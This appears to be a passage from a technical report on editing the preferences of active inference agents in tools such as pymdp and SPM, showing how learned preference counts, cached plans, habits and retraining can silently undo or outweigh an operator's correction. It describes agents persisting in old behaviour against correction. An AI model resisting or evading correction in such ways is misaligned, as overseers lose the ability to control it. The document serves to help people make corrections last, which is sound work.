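The simplest repair is to build a new agent from the edited C and H, along with the old agent's other arrays and learning tallies, so that the constructor computes a matching I. The depth may also need to change. The notebook uses a depth of 7 when the agents start in the center, but 14 when they start in the opposite corner, twelve moves from the goal. If a new goal is further away than the depth allows, I contains no route to it from the agent's position, and C cannot guide the agent at that distance.

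H can't express some preferences, such as "the arm with the cheese", because it is a set of separate lists over hidden states. An operator could mark the left arm after the rat has read the cue, but on the next trial the cheese might be on the right.

### SPM, ActiveInference.jl and RxInfer

Researchers first built active inference agents of this kind in SPM, a MATLAB package for analyzing brain data. The modeler fills in a structure and passes it to the main routine, `spm_MDP_VB_X.m`, which simulates a whole trial before returning. Between trials, the edit is simple:

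```matlab
mdp.C{2} = repmat([0; -3; 2], 1, T);   % one column per time step
MDP = spm_MDP_VB_X(mdp);
```

A test script in pymdp's repository, which the developers use to check their results against SPM, has the same layout, with one matrix for each kind of observation and one column for each time step. Here the columns do correspond to fixed times in the trial, so a modeler can write in a change of preference halfway through. But the planner scores future steps with the columns for those steps, so the rat can anticipate the change and prepare, for instance by waiting near the arm it is about to like. A real correction comes without warning, and to make one mid-trial the modeler would have to modify the routine itself.

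*Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (2024) presents a version of pymdp for the programming language Julia. One object holds the arrays A to E together with the agent's current beliefs and settings. The user calls separate functions for perception, planning and action, so there is room for an edit between any two steps:

```julia
aif.C[2] = [0.0, -3.0, 2.0]   # Julia counts from one
```

The paper calls preference priors "immutable" in reference to their role in the theory, but it also shows how to change an existing agent's parameters with a companion package, ActionModels. In the version the paper describes, the library learns only A, B and D, so it won't overwrite an edited C.

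The paper's description of C could mislead an operator about units. It defines C as a probability distribution, but its worked example uses 0 for neutral outcomes, 3 for a reward and a negative number for a loss, which only make sense as relative log-probabilities. If an operator enters the rat's original preferences as probabilities (0.118, 0.876 and 0.006) in a toolkit that expects logarithms, the software applies the softmax to them and gets 0.25, 0.53 and 0.22. The error is easy to miss because the outcomes are still in the right order, but the preference for cheese over shock has shrunk from 5 nats to 0.87.

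RxInfer, another Julia library, performs inference by passing messages through a graph of variables, and some researchers have used it for active inference. A model in RxInfer needn't contain an array called C. The programmer creates a node for each future state or observation and gives it a prior distribution centered on the goal, and inference then finds actions that would make those goals come true. A program that plans afresh at each step can supply the goals as data:

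```julia
goals = fill(new_goal, horizon)
result = infer(model = planner(), data = (goal = goals, state = current_state))
```

The programmer chooses the names `planner`, `goal` and `state`. An edit to the preferences has to reach every future node. Some programs may keep a list of goals for, say, the next ten steps, and at each step drop the first and add one at the end. If the operator changes only the target used for added goals, the list still contains nine old goals after the next step, and the last of them disappears nine steps later. Until then the agent plans for a mixture of old and new goals.

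### Preferences that a higher level sets

In a hierarchical agent, an upper level plans slowly over broad stages, and a lower level plans the individual moves. The upper level can control the lower one by setting its C. For example, a rat's upper level might choose between feeding and resting every ten moves. It sets the value of cheese in the lower level's C to 2 for feeding and 0 for resting. If an operator changes this value to −3 at move 4 of a feeding stage, the rat avoids cheese for six moves. Then the upper level chooses feeding again and sets the value back to 2.

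A lasting correction has to go into one of two places in the upper level. Changing the values that belong to each stage alters what the rat does when it feeds. Changing the upper level's own preferences alters how often the rat chooses to feed, but it still goes after cheese when it does. An operator who wants the rat never to eat cheese therefore has to change the values for every stage in which cheese has a high value. The self-driving car of Constant and colleagues has only one level, but it has separate preferences for ordinary driving and emergencies, so a correction to the ordinary preferences alone has no effect once the car detects a siren.

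### Checks after an edit

The first check is to read C back from the object that chooses the actions, which may not be the object the operator edited. In a batch, every agent needs this check. If a run is split into parts, so does any agent stored in the state passed from one part to the next. Converting the entries of C to probabilities also reveals mistakes with units. If the agent uses inductive planning, H and I need to be read back in the same way.

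The second is to run the planner with the old and the new preferences on the same beliefs, before the agent acts:

```python
q_old, score_old = old_agent.infer_policies(qs)
q_new, score_new = agent.infer_policies(qs)
```

The beliefs `qs` should describe a situation in which the edit ought to matter, such as the moment after the rat reads the cue. On the three-by-three grid, an agent that plans one move ahead from the center would get identical scores before and after the edit, because neither goal is within its reach. If the scores don't change even in a well-chosen situation, the planner is probably reading another copy of C, or someone has set pymdp's `use_utility` option to false, which leaves preferences out of the score. If the scores change but the favored action doesn't, the planner is using the edited preferences, but the edit is too small or something else, such as I or a habit,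 outweighs it. The scores are more informative than the policy probabilities, which can hide a sizable change at pymdp's default gamma.

If a neural network translates raw inputs into the agent's observations, as in one of pymdp's tutorials, the test should start with raw inputs, because the entry for cheese in C applies to whatever the network labels as cheese.

After that, the agent should run long enough to pass every event that could undo the edit. Depending on the design, these include the next decision by a higher level, the next learning update (some agents also learn C itself) and a restart from a file saved before the edit, which brings back the old preferences. The operator should also keep a record of C. In *Graph worlds*, the results of a rollout include the agent's actions, observations, beliefs and policy scores, but not its preferences, so nobody could tell from the results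 alone when an old C had returned.

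## Preferences that the agent learns or computes for itself

An old C can also return because the agent learns or computes it for itself. In the examples so far, a designer wrote the preferences. Other agents derive theirs from experience, from the distance to a goal or from demonstrations. An operator can often still read C in such an agent, and sometimes overwrite it, but the change lasts only if it also changes what the agent derives C from.

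### Learning to prefer what happens often

A discrete agent can learn its preferences by keeping a Dirichlet count, or running tally, of each outcome. After each trial, the agent adds the number of times $n_i$ that it observed outcome $i$, multiplied by a learning rate $\alpha$. The preferred probability of the outcome is its share of the total:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + \alpha\, n_i \qquad\qquad P_C(o_i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}$$

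In the log form the planner uses, an outcome's entry is therefore $\ln c_i$, up to a constant. The more often the agent observes an outcome, the more it prefers that outcome. This follows from treating preferences as expectations, though it is a strange account of wanting.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested preference learning on a three-by-three version of FrozenLake, with a frisbee as the goal. The agent observes its position and a score, which is positive at the frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere. In their main experiment, they set the preferences by hand to 4 nats for the positive score and −4 for the negative one, a probability ratio of about 3,000 to 1. To study learning, they removed these values and started every preference count at 1, so the agent initially had no preference between the frisbee and the hole.

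In ten runs of this version, agents came to seek whichever they kept reaching, the hole or the frisbee. Either preference grows quickly because an agent that reaches the hole or the frisbee cannot leave, and observes the same score until its 15 moves are up. In ten further simulations, the agents also had to learn which observations to expect at each location. They explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole.

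The experimenters count an agent as successful if it settles into consistent behavior, so they don't regard this as a failure. They concede, however, that it is "clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives" when the problem is to maximize a given reward, as it is for an operator who wants the frisbee. The learned preferences also differ from one time step to the next, so correcting an agent that seeks the hole means changing the values for every step at which it might be there.

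In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), Sajid, Tigas and colleagues extended the method to larger worlds with a mechanism called Pepper. They trained a neural network to model the environment, then froze its weights. After that, only the preference counts, which again started from 1, could change. The agent planned at decision time by scoring random action sequences of up to 15 steps against its current preferences.

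Ten agents spent 50 episodes of 50 steps each on a 16-by-16 FrozenLake map. Some learned preferences over kinds of tile, and most of their counts went to neutral tiles, which cover most of the map. Others learned preferences over the network's internal states. These agents stayed in a small area when the map was fixed and explored most when it changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they explored less again and went to whichever of two preferred places was closer to their starting point. In a second environment, a three-dimensional room with colored floor tiles, three agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and those that started beside a wall stayed there.

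An operator could edit preferences over tiles more easily than preferences over internal states. The tiles have only four categories, each with a known meaning. The internal states have 50 dimensions with 64 unlabeled categories each, for a total of 3,200 counts. In one agent, the counts accumulated in category 25. To find out what that category represents, an operator would have to feed the network images and see which ones activate it. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues warn that by giving up an explicit reward they lose "the only clear communication channel that can be used by a designer", and they advise against using Pepper where someone must control the agent, as in autonomous vehicles.

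### How many observations undo an edit

Suppose the rat in the maze learned its preferences this way, with a learning rate of 1 and one observed outcome per trial. It started with a count of 1 for each outcome, and has since found nothing 19 times, found cheese 147 times and never received a shock. Its counts are now 20, 148 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.118, 0.876 and 0.006, the same as its earlier hand-written preferences.

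The operator swaps cheese and shock in C but leaves the counts alone, so the edit lasts only one trial. On that trial, the rat goes to the shock. The agent then adds one to its shock count, recomputes C from counts of 20, 148 and 2, and prefers cheese again, by 4.3 nats instead of 5.

Editing the counts works better, but the operator has to choose their size as well as their proportions. The table shows how much cheese the rat must observe before cheese ranks above shock again, if it observes nothing else.

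| What the operator changes | Counts for nothing, cheese and shock | Cheese observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only C | 20, 148, 1 | None, since the next update restores the old order |
| Counts, entered as the desired probabilities | 0.118, 0.006, 0.876 | 1 |
| Counts, with cheese and shock swapped | 20, 1, 148 | 148 |
| The swapped counts times ten | 200, 10, 1,480 | 1,471 |

The last three rows describe the same preferences, to within rounding, and the rat would behave identically on the first trial after each edit. In general, cheese becomes as preferred as shock after $N(p_{shock}-p_{cheese})/\alpha$ observations, where $N$ is the total of the new counts and the $p$'s are the new probabilities. An operator who checks only the probabilities can't tell whether an edit will last for a thousand trials or one.

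The rat's choices also affect what it observes. After the operator swaps the counts, the rat seeks out the shock, and every shock it gets strengthens the new preference. The cheese count catches up only if the rat keeps receiving cheese it didn't choose, for example from a keeper who feeds it after each trial. So an edit to the counts tends to last if the agent can easily obtain what it now prefers, and to fade if that is rare or out of reach. Rewriting C before every trial would also work eventually, because each rewrite sends the rat to the shock, and after 147 shocks the counts for shock and cheese would be equal.

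Large counts slow down later learning too. In the FrozenLake study, a Bayesian reinforcement learner kept counts of where the reward was, and the experimenters swapped the frisbee and the hole five times in 500 episodes. Each recovery took more episodes than the last because the counts had grown. These counts described the environment rather than a preference, but preference counts follow the same arithmetic.

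*An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) notes that counts entrench an agent's beliefs in this way unless the designer adds decay, or "forgetting". If the rat's counts shrink by 5% before each new observation, cheese overtakes the swapped counts after 42 observations instead of 148. In a variant of the Pepper experiment, five agents had their preferences reset every five episodes and kept exploring instead of settling. An edit to their counts would last five episodes at most. Forgetting therefore makes it easier to correct an agent through new experience, but it also makes a direct edit wear off sooner.

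The operator can instead stop the learning by setting $\alpha$ to zero. An edit to C then lasts unless the program recomputes C from the counts at every decision. In that case, the operator has to edit the counts as well.

### Preferences that mark the way to a goal

Other agents compute C from a goal. pymdp's inductive planning uses a separate matrix to guide a short-sighted agent to a distant goal. A designer can instead fill C with values that rise toward the goal, so that the agent only has to step to the best neighboring square. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* set such values by hand. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, let the agent learn them, using a rule adapted from a method in control theory called Z-learning:

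1. The agent keeps a number $c(o)$, the desirability of each observation. When it moves, it notes the observation it left, $o_t$, the reward for the move, $r_t$, and the observation it reached, $o_{t+1}$.
2. It multiplies the desirability of $o_{t+1}$ by $\exp(r_t)$. An ordinary move has a small negative reward, so this factor is a little below 1.
3. It moves the desirability of $o_t$ toward this product, closing a fraction $\eta_t$ of the gap between them: $c(o_t) \leftarrow c(o_t) + \eta_t\,[e^{r_t} c(o_{t+1}) - c(o_t)]$.
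4. The learning rate is $\eta_t = k/(k+t)$, where $k$ is a constant. Paul and colleagues set it above 10,000, so new information outweighs the old estimate for at least the first 10,000 steps.
5. A softmax of all the desirabilities gives C.

Suppose an agent learns while always walking right along a corridor of five squares, with the goal at the right end. The goal's desirability is fixed at 1, and each move carries a penalty of 0.5. On the first trip, only the square next to the goal gains any desirability. On the next trip, some of this passes to the square before it, and so on back to the start. The desirabilities settle at 0.135, 0.223, 0.368, 0.607 and 1 from left to right, each of the first four being 0.607 times the one to its right.

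In reinforcement learning, a value function is a table of how much reward the agent can expect from each state onward. The learned C is close to a value function, since desirability in Z-learning is the exponential of such a value. C therefore describes how to get to the goal as well as which goal to pursue, and an edit to C has to change both.

Suppose the operator wants to move the goal to the left end, and so sets the leftmost entry to 1 and the rightmost to 0. An agent in the middle square compares its neighbors, 0.223 on the left and 0.607 on the right, and goes right. The old goal is now 0, so the agent then steps back to the middle. Without further learning, it will repeat these two moves forever. Only an agent that starts in one of the two leftmost squares will reach the new goal. A proper correction changes four of the five entries, since the middle one is the same for both goals.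 In the largest of Paul and colleagues' grids, which has 497 open squares, nearly every entry would need a new value. The operator could compute the values from the agent's B array or let the agent relearn them, but relearning also requires moving the reward, which comes from the environment.

The same study includes an agent that doesn't need this trail of values. It marks only the goal in C and plans backward from a fixed horizon, using the current C to work out at decision time how good each square is as a step toward the goal. Moving the goal takes two changes to C, setting the old location to 0 and the new one to 1.

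Paul and colleagues tested both agents on a grid with 204 open squares and 25% noise in movement and observation, moving the goal to a random place every ten episodes. The backward planner, looking 80 steps ahead, did best. It beat Dyna-Q, a reinforcement learner with a model of its environment, which Paul and colleagues credit to the planner's "re-definable" preferences. The one-step agent with a learned C did less well, though it recovered faster than a Q-learning agent. Because the two active inference agents differ in both planning depth and the form of C, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. In practice the two factors are linked, because a C that marks only the goal is of little use to an agent that can't look far ahead.

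Planning backward takes more computation. In the smallest grid, which has 50 open squares and four possible moves, a horizon of 30 steps requires about 6,000 evaluations, compared with 200 for the one-step agent. That increase is modest, given that it lets the operator move the goal with two changes. But the backward planner's program can undo an edit, because each time the agent reaches the environment's goal location, the program rewrites C to mark only that location. If the operator has redirected the agent elsewhere and it crosses the old goal on the way, the program restores the old preference.

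### Preferences learned from demonstrations

A designer who can't write down a preference may still be able to show the agent good behavior. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from an expert. The network estimates how likely the expert would be to see each possible next observation given the current one, and the agent uses these estimates as its preferences.

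Shin and colleagues call this a local preference because it depends on where the agent is now. One of their test tasks was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to back away from a hilltop goal to gain enough speed to reach it. A hand-set preference for being close to the goal discourages backing away, and agents trained with one learned little. Agents with the learned preference did much better, averaged over 50 runs. They performed about as well on this task as behavioral cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, but cloning did better on a pole-balancing task. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple environments and that training was unstable.

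The preference in this network is a set of weights that predict the expert's next observation. The goal appears only as the place where the expert's trips end, so an operator who wants the car to stop halfway up the hill has no goal entry to change. The operator could replace the whole network with a hand-written preference, but that approach failed on MountainCar. Otherwise the operator needs new demonstrations. Shin and colleagues took theirs from agents that others had already trained, so this could mean training a new expert first. The preferences affect the agent's actions only through a second network, which estimates expected free energy, so that network would need retraining as well.

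*Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller with a preference network that takes a goal as input and predicts a series of preferred future states. The goal can be a written instruction, an image of the desired result or a vector that the agent learned. The policy network receives the preferred state as one of its inputs, so an operator can, at least in principle, affect the next action by giving a new instruction or image, without any retraining.

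This probably works better when the new goal resembles those in training. The agent learned each task from five demonstrations and its own successes. It succeeded at least 97% of the time on 23 of 32 simulated tasks. In most of these the goal changed between episodes, so the controller can handle some variation within a task. However, when the task was simply to reach a target, it succeeded only 36% of the time in simulation (94% in a version with a wall) and 34% on a real arm. Nguyen and colleagues don't test switching a trained agent to another task or changing the goal during an episode. A robot trained only to move a kettle would probably need demonstrations before it could follow an instruction to open the microwave.

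Further training could also work against a correction. During training, the agent's reward for an imagined step is

$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) + \text{a small bonus for uncertainty}$$

where $r^o$ is the reward it predicts for its own imagined path and $r^p$ the reward it predicts for the preferred path. The difference in brackets is the "preference regret". When the preferred path promises more reward, the agent pays a penalty for falling short of it. When it promises less, the penalty becomes a bonus, and Nguyen and colleagues present this as protection against poor demonstrations. But a safety correction often costs reward. If an operator tells the robot to carry the kettle slowly and this lowers the predicted reward, training will treat the new preference like a bad demonstration and encourage the robot to outdo it. The operator would have to change the reward as well as the goal.

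### What it costs to freeze learned preferences

One can reply that designers don't have to build agents that learn or compute their own preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* leaves learning preferences from counts to future work, and the published version of ActiveInference.jl doesn't support learning C. A designer can also let an agent learn for a while, inspect the result and then freeze it. This is a good reply for small agents, where freezing may only require setting a learning rate to zero.

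Freezing an agent's preferences keeps whatever it has learned so far, including preferences it learned by accident. An agent that has learned to seek holes goes on seeking them until someone corrects it. Sajid, Ball and colleagues propose learned preferences for cases in which the designer doesn't know enough to write them, but an operator who freezes and edits them needs that same knowledge. A frozen trail of values also fits the maze only as it was during learning. If someone puts up a wall, a one-step agent may walk into it and stay there, even though its goal hasn't changed. Freezing a preference network stops it from drifting but doesn't make it easier to edit.

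With Dirichlet counts, the operator can compromise by letting the agent keep learning and adding a fixed correction to C each time the agent recomputes the array. For example, the operator could subtract 10 from the rat's entry for cheese. The learned part of the entry grows only with the logarithm of the count, so if the count for observing nothing stays at 20, the rat would have to observe cheese about 440,000 times before it preferred cheese to nothing again. The operator still has to know which entry stands for cheese, which would be hard to find out among Pepper's 3,200 unlabeled counts.

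## Habits that outweigh an edited preference

Even if C holds the right values and nothing changes them back, the rat may keep turning left. C affects a decision only through each policy's expected free energy, which the agent combines with the habit prior, E. If the rat turned left often enough while it still wanted cheese, E may favor the left arm so strongly that the new values in C don't change the rat's choice.

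### Where habits come from

In pymdp, a habit comes from the designer, who can give the agent a vector E with one probability for each policy. pymdp's learning function updates only A and B, so E stays the same unless somebody writes extra code. Many designers leave E flat, which makes all policies equally probable. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), for example, assumes this, though it mentions that past actions could make some policies more probable.

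Other agents learn E by counting their own choices. They keep a Dirichlet count for each policy and add one to it each time they follow that policy. As with learned preferences, the probability of each policy in E is its share of the total. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* reprints the header of an SPM routine that learns habits this way by default, with an option to turn the learning off.

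*A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* uses this rule, as does *Everything is connected* (Adams, Vincent and colleagues, 2022), a study of how delusions might arise. When the agent in the second paper isn't sure which policy it followed, it divides the count among the possible policies according to their probabilities.

The rule doesn't include C or any observation. As Adams and colleagues point out, a habit gains strength each time the agent performs it, whether or not the agent prefers the result. In the usual reinforcement learning account, by contrast, an action becomes more likely because it led to reward. C shapes E only indirectly, through the choices the agent made while it had those preferences. Editing C changes future scores but not the counts from past choices.

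This kind of habit also doesn't depend on where the cheese is. If the rat learned to turn left while the cheese was on the left, the same habit takes it to the shock after someone moves the cheese. If the cheese had been on each side equally often, the rat would have turned both ways equally often and E would favor neither. Strong habits therefore form when the agent keeps choosing the same policy, as a robot that does one job all day might.

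### The break-even point

Call the habitual policy $\pi_h$ and the policy that the new preferences favor $\pi_n$. It follows from the earlier formula for the odds between two policies that the habitual policy stays the more probable one if

$$\ln\frac{E(\pi_h)}{E(\pi_n)} > \gamma\,\big[G(\pi_h)-G(\pi_n)\big]$$

The simplified rat from earlier knows the cheese is on the left and can only go left or right. After the operator swaps the values of cheese and shock, going right scores 5 nats better than going left. With gamma at 1, the rat is still more likely to go left if the ratio of left to right in E exceeds $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. If E is 0.999 for left and 0.001 for right, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 6.9, which exceeds 5 by 1.9, so the rat goes left with a probability of about 0.87.

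Nobody could have noticed this habit by watching the rat before the edit, because the habit and the preference for cheese both favored going left, with combined odds of about 148,000 to 1. To discover that the rat would go left even without preferring the cheese, an operator would have needed to print E or run the planner with the swapped preferences.

At pymdp's default gamma of 16, the threshold rises to 80 nats. E would have to favor left by more than $5\times10^{34}$ to 1, so a habit of 999 to 1 has practically no effect on the choice between cheese and shock. Small corrections can still fail, because the threshold shrinks with the gap between the policies, and the same habit outweighs any gap below 0.43 nats. Suppose the left arm holds fresh cheese, with a value of 2, and the operator wants the rat to take stale cheese from the right arm instead, and so sets its value to 2.3. The preference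 contributes 4.8 nats in favor of right and the habit 6.9 in favor of left, so the rat goes left with a probability of 0.89.

A zero in E for a policy is more serious, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No preference, however strong, can then make the agent choose that policy unless the software first replaces the zero with a tiny positive number.

### How many repetitions make a habit

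Suppose the rat learns E, starting with a count of 1 for each arm, and always turns left. After $n$ trials its counts are $n+1$ and 1. There are two conventions for turning counts into the logarithm that the planner needs:

- The log of the mean takes each policy's share of the counts and then its logarithm. The advantage of left over right is $\ln(n+1)$. Paul and colleagues use the mean when they learn other arrays, and the probabilities in the examples here follow this convention.
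- The mean of the log averages the logarithm over all the probabilities that the counts leave open. This requires the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large counts and well below it for small ones. The advantage of left over right becomes $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, use digamma functions in their learning rules.

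The table shows how many left turns it takes before the habit outweighs the swapped preferences.

| Gamma | Threshold in nats | Left turns, log of the mean | Left turns, mean of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 148 | 83 |
| 2 | 10 | 22,026 | 12,367 |
| 16 | 80 | $5.5\times10^{34}$ | $3.1\times10^{34}$ |

The second convention builds habits faster because it gives a rarely tried policy a lower probability than its share of the counts. An operator assessing whether a habit is dangerous should therefore check which convention the software uses.

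The starting counts matter at least as much. Adams and colleagues call them "habit resistance" and vary them from 2 to 600. At 600 for each arm, with gamma at 1 and using the log of the mean, the rat would have to turn left about 88,000 times for the habit to outweigh the edited preference.

How long a habit survives the edit depends on how the agent picks its actions. If a rat always takes the most probable action and has turned left 148 times before the edit, it will never turn right, because each further left turn strengthens the habit. After only 147 left turns, it would have turned right at the first opportunity.

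A rat that draws its actions at random loses the habit by itself. Suppose its counts are 999 for left and 1 for right when the operator makes the edit. At first it turns right on about one trial in eight. The first right turn doubles the count for right, which lowers the probability of going left from 0.87 to 0.77. After six right turns, right is the more probable choice. On average this takes about 23 trials, and on about 17 of them the rat eats cheese that the operator no longer wants it to eat.

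### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to tell whether an animal acts from habit. The animal first learns an action that earns food, such as pressing a lever. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, often by letting the animal eat its fill, and lets it press the lever again. The lever usually delivers nothing during this test, so the animal can't learn from it that pressing is no longer worthwhile. If the animal presses because it wants the food, it should press less from the start.

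*A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* summarizes results showing that moderately trained rats adapt with little or no difficulty, while overtrained rats carry on as before. It reports the same for overtrained people, though the evidence for this is weaker. Sanne de Wit and others published five failed attempts to produce such habits in people in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), and psychologists still disagree about whether longer training is enough to produce them.

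Experiments with people need another way to devalue the outcome. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, participants swiped a trackball to collect gold and silver coins, which went into separate virtual piggy banks. The experimenters told them that one bank was full, then showed them the cues for both kinds of coin together and let them choose freely. Being told that a bank is full is closer to an edit to C than a large meal is, because it changes what an outcome is worth without any new experience of that outcome.

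### Outcome devaluation in simulated agents

Friston and colleagues simulated outcome devaluation in a T-maze by editing the preference vector C between trials. Their simulated rat makes two moves per trial and can't leave an arm that may hold a reward once it has entered. It chooses among eleven policies. Ten are action sequences, and the eleventh is the habit, a rule that predicts the next state from the current one. The rat learns this rule by observing its own behavior, so the habit can include reading the cue and then going where it points, which is more flexible than always turning left.

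The reward stayed in the same place for 64 trials. In one run, the experimenters changed the preferences at trial 48 so that the neutral outcome became the preferred one. By then the rat was acting on habit, so it kept collecting the reward it no longer preferred, and each repetition strengthened the habit. In another run, they made the same change after 16 trials. The rat switched immediately, before it had encountered the devalued reward, and later formed a habit that suited its new preferences.

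These are illustrations, with one run for each timing, and they don't show exactly where the edit stops working. They also aren't a clean test of the break-even condition, because the agent's policy probabilities include F, the penalty for explaining past observations badly. Friston and colleagues say their agent selects the habit because it explains those observations better than an action sequence that predicts the same behavior. This adds $F(\pi_n) - F(\pi_h)$ to the habit's side of the inequality, so a habit can outweigh the edited preference with a smaller advantage in E. This may be one reason their agent's habit took over within 48 trials.

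A reinforcement learning model in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* shows the same pattern for a different reason. It plans only when its stored values leave enough doubt about which action is better. After 40 training trials, enough doubt remained that the agent planned and changed its behavior right after the devaluation. After 240 trials, there was little doubt left, so the agent no longer planned, and its behavior didn't change right away. The delay came from this lack of planning rather than from a prior over policies that outweighed the new preference.

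### Stored plans that never consult C

An active inference agent can also save time by storing policy probabilities in a cache and reusing them in later trials. In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) gave such a cache to an agent with 17 policies in a double T-maze. Four of the maze's ten locations can hold a reward. A hidden context determines which one does, and the reward appears there 95% of the time. The rewarded location stayed the same for 20 trials, then changed for the next 20. The results are averages over 100 simulations.

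Maisto and colleagues compared three ways of using the cache. Each skips some computation when a stored policy has a probability above 0.9:

| When the agent consults the cache | What it skips | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial starts | All planning | 0.0054 seconds |
| While predicting its next state | The rest of the planning | 0.0060 seconds |
| While scoring a policy | The remaining steps of that policy | 0.0083 seconds |

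The agent that checked its cache before each trial began to act from habit around trial 5. When the reward moved at trial 21, it kept going to the old place for a few trials. The missing rewards made it unsure of the context, which lowered the probability of the stored policy below 0.9. The agent then planned again, found the new place and went back to acting from habit around trial 30. The other two versions behaved similarly, though the second always planned its first move and used the cache for the rest of the trial.

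Maisto and colleagues moved the reward but did not change the agent's preferences, and they list fixed preferences among the conditions for caching to work. An edit to C would probably be harder for the agent to recover from than a moved reward. Suppose the operator lowers the reward's value in C at trial 15. The agent checks its cache, finds a policy above the threshold and follows it to the usual place. The reward is there, as predicted, so the agent's uncertainty about the context does not rise and it does not plan. Because it updates its cache only after planning, the old policy stays in the cache. The new C might take effect only when the reward is missing, which occurs about once in 20 trials, and one missing reward may not raise uncertainty enough to trigger planning.

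Neither a stronger edit nor a higher gamma would help, because an agent that skips planning computes no scores to compare. The cache has to go. The operator can erase it together with the old preferences, or set the threshold to 1 for a while, so that the agent plans on every trial and gradually replaces the stored values. A programmer could also store a copy of C with the cache and have the agent discard the cache whenever the two no longer match. In this maze the cost would be small, since the agent needed only about five trials to form its first habit. (A policy network that learned from the old preferences has much the same problem, but has no cache to erase.)

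### Removing the habit with the old preference

If the habit is in E, the most direct remedy is to flatten E in the same step as the edit to C. In the current version of pymdp this takes one more line:

```python
flat_E = jnp.ones_like(agent.E) / agent.E.shape[-1]
agent = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C, x.E), agent, (new_C, flat_E))
```

In an agent that learns its habits, the operator has to reset the counts as well, or the next update will restore the old E. If the operator resets the counts for both arms to 1, a rat with gamma at 1 needs only 148 right turns to form a habit that would outweigh the next correction. Larger equal counts delay this.

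A designer may have used E to keep the agent away from certain policies, and flattening all of E would remove that protection. If E gave climbing out of the maze a very low probability, the rat may try it once E is flat. It is safer to equalize the probabilities of only the policies whose order the edit was meant to change, here the left and right arms.

Raising gamma is simpler and leaves E intact. With the 999-to-1 habit, any gamma above 1.38 makes the rat more likely to choose the right arm than the left, and at 2 it goes left only about 4% of the time. But a higher gamma also makes the agent more decisive about everything else, so it acts more consistently on any mistakes that remain in C.

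The change may also not last, because some agents adjust gamma themselves. In the simulations of Adams and colleagues, gamma rises when policies with good scores gain probability during a trial, and falls when policies with bad scores do. After an edit, a habitual left turn has a bad score but still gains probability. Applying this kind of rule once to the rat with the 999-to-1 habit would lower gamma from 1 to about 0.6, and a habit of 21 to 1 would then be enough to outweigh the edit. If the new value carries over to the next trial, the habit will have reduced the influence of the preferences that oppose it.

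Turning habit learning off is a good precaution for an agent that has no habits yet, but if the agent already has one, the operator should flatten E before stopping the learning. If the operator instead freezes E at 0.999 and 0.001, the rat that samples its actions will go left 87% of the time indefinitely, whereas with learning on, it would have lost the habit after a few dozen trials.

### Why keep habits at all

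The main argument against building agents with a flat E and no cache is the amount of computation that planning requires. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the trade-off in terms of reinforcement learning, where looking up a stored value takes little computation but is inflexible, while planning with a model is flexible but takes much more. Fractions of a second hardly matter in a maze with 17 policies, but planning time rises steeply for an agent that looks many moves ahead.

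However, E alone saves none of this work, because the standard agent computes the expected free energy of every policy before adding the logarithm of E. To save time, it has to use E to choose which policies to score, which makes the habit much harder to override. Maisto and colleagues describe something similar, called Ockham's window, in which a habit that is far more probable than the alternatives excludes them from consideration. Suppose the rat scores only policies with at least a hundredth of the probability of the most habitual one. With E at 0.999 and 0.001, it never scores the right arm, so the edit fails even at a gamma of 16.

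Habits can also improve decisions. Adams and colleagues' agent chose between two cards on each of 250 trials, with advice that was correct about 90% of the time. It couldn't carry beliefs about the advisor from one trial to the next. With starting counts of 600, which kept it from forming habits, it picked the right card 53.6% of the time. With starting counts of 2, it formed a habit of trusting the advisor, which served as a kind of memory, and it picked the right card 72% of the time. In other runs, the advisor was unreliable for the first 125 trials and reliable for the rest. An agent that treated its feedback as only 75% accurate formed a habit of distrust and misjudged the advisor on about 41% of all trials. Since the agent's beliefs partly depend on which policy it thinks it is following, a habit can distort its beliefs as well as its actions.

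If someone may need to correct an agent, its habits are probably better stored in a cache than in E. An operator can erase a cache and lose only time, because the agent can recompute its contents from the current C. But the counts in E may hold information that exists nowhere else in the agent, as they did for the agent with the advisor, and the operator can't easily separate useful experience from counts that only reflect the old preference.

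## When the agent's world model works against the edit

A correct edit to an agent's C can fail even if the agent has no habits and nothing ever rewrites C. The planner compares preferences with what the agent's world model, here the arrays A and B, predicts for each policy, rather than with the world itself.

### When every policy predicts the same

Say an operator raises the entry for one outcome, $o_k$, by an amount $\delta$. This changes the gap between two policies by

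$$\Delta\big[G(\pi_2)-G(\pi_1)\big] = \delta\,\big[Q(o_k|\pi_1)-Q(o_k|\pi_2)\big]$$

where a positive value favors $\pi_1$. If the model gives the outcome the same probability under every policy, the right-hand side is zero and the ranking stays as it was, however large $\delta$ is.

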